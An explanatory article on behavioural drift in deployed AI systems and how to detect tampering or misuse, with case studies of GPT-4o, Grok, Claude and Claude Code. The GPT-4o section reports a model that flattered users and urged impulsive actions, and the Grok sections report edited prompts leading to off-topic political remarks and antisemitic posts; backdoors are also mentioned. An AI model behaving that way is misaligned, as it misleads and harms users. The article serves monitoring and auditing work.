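# Behavioural drift in deployed AI systems: how to record it and detect changes caused by tampering or misuse

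## What behavioural drift is and what can cause it

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI system responds to comparable inputs. A bank's chatbot has drifted if it used to hand fraud complaints to a human and now tries to settle them itself. So has a coding assistant whose programs get a little worse each month. The change can be sudden or gradual, and it can have any cause, such as a new version from the developer, a faulty server, or an intruder who rewrote the system's instructions. Drift matters mostly because people rely on old tests. A company that picks a model after a trial, or a regulator that accepts an audit, then assumes that the system in use still behaves like the one that was tested.

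That assumption can fail within a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth still ran under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Anyone relying on the first year's audit would have overestimated the bias, and the model's replies gave no sign of the change.

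Behavioural drift is different from two older ideas in machine learning, data drift and concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, a company uses a program trained on English emails to sort its customer emails, then opens a branch in Mexico, and half the emails now arrive in Spanish. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer, as when parliament raises a tax allowance and a tax assistant keeps quoting last year's figure. In both examples the model may be identical, bit for bit, to the one that worked well before. If *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer and *a* the system's actual response, data drift is a change in P(*x*), concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), and behavioural drift is a change in P(*a* | *x*). To look for behavioural drift, a tester holds the inputs fixed and checks whether the responses have changed, regardless of whether the original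 responses were correct.

Behavioural drift has no settled definition. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reserves the term "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate what an application requires of the model, while *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to variation in the outputs when one prompt is repeated exactly. For detection, a definition that includes intended changes and excludes variation between repeats is more useful, because an outsider who notices a change usually cannot know whether anybody intended it, and outputs vary between repeats even when nothing has changed.

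### The layers of a deployed system

A product name such as GPT-5 refers to a system of several parts, including the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into a model layer, a system layer (instructions, filters, retrieval, tools and routing) and a surface layer (differences between versions of the product, such as the public chatbot and the one sold to programmers). It calls a change "silent" if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. These categories are a good start, but an investigator needs finer ones.

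The lowest layer of a deployed system is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a usually small dataset, changes them, and so does quantisation, which stores them at lower precision to save memory. A provider can also replace the weights entirely under the same name, because many of the names customers use are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model as "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases behind that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes, but only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish a central list of the dated version behind each alias. The effects can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language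 Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Serving software and hardware turn the weights into answers, and two companies that host the same freely downloadable weights may run them differently. Together AI serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compact number format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose which format it uses. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. Editing one sentence of it can change tone or refusals in every conversation at once. Safety filters are separate programs that block some inputs or outputs, and a stricter filter looks to the user just like a more cautious model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies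 a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where the customer bought it.

Many systems also fetch documents, call other software and keep notes from earlier sessions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the state of an agent (a system that acts through tools as well as producing text) at round *r* as

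$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathrm{Tools}_r, E_r),$$

where *G* is the user's goal, *C* the conversation so far, *M* the memory and retrieved material, Tools the tools on offer and *E* the environment, such as the clock or the contents of a database. The software assembles a text from this state and passes it to the model. It then turns the model's output into an action, observes the result and updates the state for the next round. So if a customer types the same refund request on two days, and the refund policy in the document store has changed overnight, the model has received two different inputs. A small difference early in the loop can also grow, since each action shapes what the agent sees next. Memory adds a further complication: it may differ from one user to the next, and then only some customers see the drift.

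Finally, the overall mix of a system's answers can change because its users change, even if its response to any given input stays the same. New groups start using the system, people learn new phrasings, and some users try to abuse it. Strictly, this is not behavioural drift, but it can look the same on a chart of last month's traffic. Reference prompts, a fixed set of inputs that a tester sends at intervals, help distinguish the two because the tester can compare responses to the same inputs over time.

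Facchini proposes a simpler division: "version drift", where the provider serves the same model in a different way, and "product drift", where the name comes to refer to another model or to none. This distinction is hard to apply from outside the provider. Abraham and Bucknall concede that for closed services they cannot directly tell whether a change under the same name comes from the model or from the system around it.

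### Four causes of the same symptom

The cause of a change is separate from the layer where it happens, and there are four main causes. An authorised update is a change that the developer or operator meant to make. A fault is a breakage or mistake, such as a document index that fails to load. Tampering is an unauthorised change to any part of the system by an outsider or an employee. Misuse is using the system for prohibited purposes, which may not change the system itself.

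Different causes can produce the same drop in a chatbot's refusal rate. Suppose a chatbot declined 98% of dangerous chemistry questions last week and declines 90% this week. The developer may have retrained it to stop refusing harmless questions and made it too permissive. The safety filter may be timing out under load and letting messages through. An intruder may have fine-tuned the weights or deleted a line of the system prompt. Or users may have shared a new way of phrasing the question, without anyone changing the system.

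Reading a model's answers more carefully will not always distinguish tampering from an authorised update, because both can consist of the same edit. They may differ only in whether the person who made the edit had permission, which the text does not show. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to identify the source of the changes their own test detects, on the grounds that any systematic change can harm the people who depend on the service.

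Reference prompts help narrow down the possible causes. If the answers to them hold steady while the live traffic looks worse, the users are a more likely cause. But a backdoor could produce the same pattern. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so it would not change the reference answers unless one of the prompts happened to contain that trigger.

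### Why identical requests get different answers

Even an untouched system seldom repeats itself exactly. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token *i* in its vocabulary it computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, *T*, flattens the probabilities when it is high and concentrates them on the top token when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy support agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At *T* = 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637 and escalates with probability 0.202, so it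 escalates about one time in five even when nothing in the system has changed. The probability of a lookup rises to 0.869 at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at *T* = 2.

In practice, the variation persists even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied for the top, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the software takes, and all the text after it may then differ.

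*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, showed how this happens on an ordinary server. The company's researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Other customers' requests therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind one's own answer. When the researchers rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. Their best version was slower in a separate speed test, taking 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished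 in 26.

Hardware can also affect a model's behaviour. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the configurations of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. This is close to a worst case, as the same model varied by about one point on a larger set of mathematics problems.

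The two groups disagree about what causes the variation. Yuan and colleagues point to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish their work, whereas Thinking Machines found that the routines give the same result every time for the same batch, and blames changes in batch size. The second explanation looks stronger, since removing the effect of batch size eliminated the variation entirely. But Yuan and colleagues' measurements do not depend on their explanation, and the measurements matter more for drift because a provider that moves its customers to new chips can change the answers they receive without changing the weights.

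One changed answer is therefore very weak evidence of drift. A test for drift should compare the distribution of answers (how often each one comes up) before and after a suspected change. Chauvin and colleagues, following earlier work, count two services as the same only if they give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. Where the responses fall into a few types, *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure: the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request.

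An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a human. The tester sends a fixed set of requests to both versions and calculates the share that get different outcomes. If 30 requests out of 1,000 end differently, the measure is 0.03. *RADE* adds that a value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the new outcome may be better.

A system that samples its answers can disagree with itself even when it has not changed. If it approves a certain request 90% of the time, two independent runs will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If an update lowers the approval rate to 80%, the old and new versions will disagree in 26% of cases. Only the 8-point difference is evidence of drift, and a tester cannot identify it without measuring how often the unchanged system disagrees with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift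 in Language Models* reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this when comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

### Three levels of access

How well a tester can make such comparisons depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. With grey-box access, they also see the probabilities of some tokens, usually as logarithms (log probabilities). With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

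The developer has white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model. A business customer who buys the service over the internet normally has black-box access and sometimes grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint (an address through which a provider serves a named model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request, for at most the 20 most likely tokens.

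Outside researchers have much the same technical access as paying customers, but less contractual freedom to use it. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking in their terms, either outright or through broad clauses against building competing products. Regulators without special inspection rights must rely on the same services and on published documents. None of the nine providers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the provider's safety report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of direct visibility into models among the gaps that hamper every kind of monitoring.

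Someone who has a model's weights can check whether they have changed by comparing two files, but the comparison will not reveal an altered document store or a failing filter.

### Measuring how good a test is

A drift test's false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there is none, and its detection rate is the probability that it reports a change that has occurred. Most tests produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, but collecting more answers can improve one without worsening the other. For example, distinguishing an approval rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, takes roughly 200 runs on each date.

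A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a test that runs all the time. Even at 1%, an hourly test would raise about 88 false alarms a year on a system that never changed. Real changes seem to be much rarer. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for a total of about 43 endpoint-years and suspected 37 changes, which is less than one per endpoint per year. An operator running that hourly test would have to investigate dozens of false alarms for each true one, and would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

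Researchers often compare tests by their AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would tolerate, a test with a high AUC may still be useless at a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand. The AUC also depends on which changes the researchers tried. A test that separates heavily fine-tuned models from their originals may be unable to detect a single edited line in a system prompt.

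## How four changes in deployed systems were noticed

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the alarm came mainly from users, and tests confirmed the problem later, if at all. The cases involved OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude models and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The changes began in different layers: the weights, the system prompt, the serving software and the agent software around the model. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, so their dates deserve more trust than their explanations.

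### GPT-4o: new weights

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025).

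The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal was used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

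Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people preferred the new answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that these users were also more likely to return each day. But some expert testers told the company that the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy.

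OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and later said this was the wrong decision. It had used the same kind of evidence to train the update and to approve it. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the more flattering model then scores better in an A/B test.

Complaints began as soon as the update was out. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, from late March, was a poor baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and company leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. A test that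 compared April's version only with March's could have caught the sudden increase in sycophancy and still missed the more gradual increase before it.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates. It did add the tests, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early measurements of live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer with GPT-5 among free users and 75% rarer among paying users.

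These figures describe GPT-4o after the rollback. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its longer follow-up give no figure for the April version, and outsiders cannot easily produce one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) explains that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and withdrew the alias for the latest version that same month. The newest dated copy OpenAI offers is from November 2024.

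### Grok: edited instructions

In February 2025, users of the social network X found that the system prompt of Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, had a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could find the instruction because xAI let them see the prompt.

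At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball salaries, wrestling and the names of a streaming service. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern and that two other news outlets confirmed it.

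xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone who had got round its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises that the company then made: to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers round the clock. The wording of the rogue instruction remains uncertain. Grok produced a text when users asked for it, but AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that the chatbot may have made it up.

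The worst episode began less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that feeds into the bot and the update brought back old instructions. For 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". By its own account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and then ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. It blamed three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone produced more of it. xAI removed the old code and reworked the system, but whatever monitoring it had set up since May had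 not prevented the failure.

xAI and its owner gave different explanations. The company's statement, reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Musk wrote the same day that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). Both may be partly right, since the instructions triggered the behaviour but a differently trained model might have followed them without praising Hitler.

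xAI has not kept the published prompts up to date. It did use the GitHub page at first, and Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such changes closely, noted a revised prompt for Grok 4 there in mid-July. But the record already had a hole in it. The passage about political correctness that xAI blamed for the July episode was absent from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. He urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was "clearly not adequate".

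In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated six other projects there in August and September. In the meantime it had added features to Grok's website and phone apps, including Skills in May 2026. It seems unlikely that the prompt stayed the same for those ten months. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the system prompts of its chat products.

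Some changes would not appear even in a complete history of the prompt. In April 2025 Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. AI Futures Project argues that publishing the prompt deters hasty edits, because they are easy to spot, but that a company with a patient plan to influence opinion could train the model's weights to carry it out instead.

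### Claude: faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs in the software that serves Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the bugs in unusual detail. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and also sells it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a bug could affect some customers and not others.

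The first bug, introduced on 5 August, at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

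The second bug was a wrong setting, in place from 25 August, on servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors in code.

The third was harder to find. To choose the next token, the server ranks the most probable ones, splitting the work across many chips. In 2024 some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the calculation could produce different top tokens, and the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. Anthropic added a workaround that December. On 26 August 2025 it deployed new code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch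 sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The symptoms also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. Between 2 and 12 September, it reversed the changes behind the second and third bugs. It began deploying a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and the fix reached Amazon's service two weeks later.

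Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the bugs. The evaluations were noisy, and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, benchmark scores based on the final answer may barely change. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

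Averages hide such a fault. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail and 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 points, which a noisy benchmark would not detect. With 16% misrouted, it rises by 3.2 points. A customer whose requests keep going to the wrong server has a failure rate 20 points higher, while most other customers see no problem. Engineers who test a correctly configured server directly will miss the fault entirely, because it lies in how requests reach the servers.

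Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use and to build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

### Claude Code: changes around the model

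The following spring, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect programmers who called the same models directly through the API, so reference prompts sent directly through the API would not have revealed the problem.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most left the setting at medium. Anthropic reversed the change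 on 7 April, having known that quality would drop but misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for its previous edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

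The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answers. Anthropic had tested the line internally for weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

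The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will release changes that might reduce quality more gradually, and it has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. It says that users who sent in specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

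### The cases compared

| Case | Layer changed | Size of the effect | Who noticed | Time from change to fix | What the provider did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Default model for all users; no published measure of severity | Some expert testers before release, users after it | About 5 days | Added sycophancy tests; said behaviour could block a launch |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Answers about Musk and Trump | Users who read the prompt | Brief; no exact figure | Reversed the edit |
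| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Off-topic political remarks in many replies | Users and reporters | Several hours | Promised published prompts, stricter review and constant monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied old instructions | Antisemitic posts | xAI, by its own account, from public posts | 16 hours | Removed the old code; published a new prompt |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Serving software | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted, plus two other bugs | Users | 30 days until the routing fix began | More sensitive evaluations, run on live systems |
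| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default setting, retained reasoning, system prompt | 3% drop on one evaluation from the prompt change; no figure for the others | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days | Broader tests of prompt changes; gradual releases |

Users' reports were important in noticing all four changes, but they revealed some much faster than others. Grok's replies were public, so a single reporter could collect them, and the GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days. Anthropic's changes affected different groups of customers on different dates, and many people saw nothing wrong. Anthropic says in both of its postmortems that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Sorting them by model, platform and software version might have revealed the pattern sooner.

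Complaints also provide different evidence from ratings, because people who complain can describe what is wrong. People who tried the new GPT-4o in the A/B test liked it, and their approval persuaded OpenAI to release it. OpenAI later rolled it back because people objected and described the problems.

The providers acknowledged all of these changes after they came to light, so the cases cannot show how common undetected drift is. They would not include a change too subtle to draw complaints, or one that a provider found and fixed without announcing it. Outside researchers have reported other possible examples, including the reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour mentioned earlier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results from August and October 2025 on the same 14 prompts. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the test itself had not changed.

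A weaker example comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which used a dated version of GPT-4o, meant to stay fixed, to judge the work of AI agents. The researchers measured how strongly the model's preferences influenced the agents in eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. The average influence fell from 1.18 to exactly zero, and they concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is possible, but a fault in the researchers' software could also produce a zero in every run, and OpenAI has not confirmed a change.

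## What a record of behaviour should contain

After a provider retires a version or an operator overwrites a prompt, an investigator can no longer measure the old system's behaviour and must rely on whatever was stored at the time, which is often very little. *Zeno* (2023), which draws on interviews with 18 people who build machine-learning systems, reports that all of them updated their models. But many teams evaluated them inconsistently and with different tools, so the history of past performance was often fragmented or lost. One team's product needed to detect filler words such as "um", and the team had to move from Google's transcription service to Amazon's after an update stopped Google's from detecting them.

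### What to store

A record should identify every part of the system that can affect an answer. The most reliable identifier for a file is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing one comma in a system prompt changes its hash, and with a modern formula, nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. Nobody can recover the prompt from its hash, so the record needs the full text as well. An operator who holds the weights can hash them too, but a customer of a closed service can record only the version name the provider reports.

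The same goes for filters, tool descriptions, the document index and the rules that route requests between models. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to disclose changes to all of these, and to the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the computing budget for each answer. The record should include the version of the serving software, the number format and the server that handled each request, since Anthropic's faults in August 2025 affected only some servers. It should also include sampling settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. A company that buys parts from several suppliers may not know all this. Rao and colleagues list missing information about model components and the difficulty of logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles to monitoring. Where a value is unknown, the company should write "unknown" rather than copy the previous value.

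The record of the behaviour itself should include the exact reference prompts and every raw output, because scores alone can mislead. Many teams use a language model to grade the answers, and the grader can drift too. Suppose the average grade falls from 90 to 85. A team that kept the old outputs can grade them again. If those also now average 85, the grader has changed and the chatbot probably has not. The record should also give the sample size for each score. A 90% success rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if it comes from 20 answers and 1.3 points if it comes from 2,000.

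The team should also run the unchanged system twice on the same requests and record how often its answers differ between runs. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that sending the same requests to the same model in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended chat answers.

Finally, the record should give the reason for each change, its expected effect, and the names of the people who proposed and approved it. The approval may be the only part of the record that distinguishes an authorised edit from tampering.

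### An invented example

The company, people and figures in the following record are invented. An electricity supplier runs a chatbot on a rented model. If a customer mentions medical equipment at home, the chatbot should pass them to a human adviser. The supplier adds a sentence to the system prompt to shorten the chatbot's replies, and tries it on 5% of customers. It logs the plan before the release, including the rule for when to reverse the change, so that nobody can adjust that rule to fit the results.

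| Part | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, 3 March, 09:30 | Change | Prompt version 31 becomes 32, with the added sentence "Answer in no more than 80 words." Full text and hash of both attached |
| | Reason | Customers abandon long replies. Expected effect: shorter answers, same number of handovers |
| | People | Proposed by L. Okafor (product); approved by M. Brandt (customer safety) |
| | Unchanged parts | Model: provider's dated version of 12 January. Filter 4.2, tool list 18, document index of 1 March. Serving software: unknown |
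| | Settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort, limit of 600 tokens |
| | Reference prompts | Set 7: 300 messages that mention medical equipment, each sent once per run |
| | Scorer | Script version 3, which checks whether the chatbot called the handover tool |
| | Baseline, 2 March | Two runs of version 31: 288 and 285 handovers. The runs differed on 9 prompts |
| | Rule | Reverse the change if handovers fall by more than 3 percentage points |
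| Result, 3 March, 15:00 | Version 32, 10:20 | 264 handovers. Differed from the first baseline run on 30 prompts. Median length fell from 142 words to 71 |
| | Decision | Brandt reversed the change at 14:05 |
| | Check, 14:30 | Version 31 again: 287 handovers |
| | Raw outputs | All 1,200 answers, with their hash |

The handover rate fell by 8 points, from 96% to 88%. Of the 30 prompts that came out differently, 27 lost their handover and 3 gained one. If the edit had made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. The two baseline runs differed on 9 prompts, split 6 to 3, which could easily happen by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 4.5 to 11.5 points, so even the low end breaks the rule. The provider might have changed the model that same morning, but the check after the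 reversal showed that handovers recovered as soon as the old prompt returned, so the edit is the likelier cause.

### Describing what an update changed

Unlike the electricity supplier, which knew which behaviour to check, a provider with thousands of customers does not know whose work an update will harm, and an average score may hide the damage. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers publish, with each update, a list of the "slices" (groups of similar inputs, such as black-and-white photographs) on which performance changed.

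For each example they compute *D*, the old version's error minus the new version's. The mean of *D*, written μ, is the overall improvement, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how uneven the improvement is. When answers are simply right or wrong, *D* is 1 if the update corrects an answer, −1 if it spoils one and 0 otherwise, which gives

$$\text{share of answers that changed} = \sigma^2 + \mu^2.$$

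Between November 2020 and February 2022, the accuracy of Google's image-tagging service on yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains rose by only 0.7 points, but about 3% of its answers changed. Roughly 1.8% of all answers went from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong, so the change in correctness per question had a mean (μ) of 0.007 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.172.

To make a ChangeList, software first groups similar inputs on which the two versions differ. It then proposes a description of each group, such as "people skiing", and a person corrects the description after labelling a small sample. Finally, the provider publishes the groups and their descriptions on a web page that customers can search.

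Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this on updates to three image taggers and three language models. For the image taggers, they found 63 statistically significant declines on a slice, 52 of them by more than 5 points. After Google's update, accuracy on stop signs fell by over 60 points. For people in black-and-white photographs it fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper tagging its archive. The 63 declines include some from EveryPixel, a service whose average accuracy fell slightly, although the researchers present them all as cases where an update helped overall and hurt a slice. The 11 declines they found for language models were not statistically significant.

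The method's slices explained only 5–17% of the variation in how the image taggers' answers changed, and finding them required a dataset with correct answers. The researchers also interviewed eight people who build or use such services. All said a ChangeList could persuade them not to adopt an update, though there were doubts that providers would keep the old version running. One developer said their project had no test set of its own.

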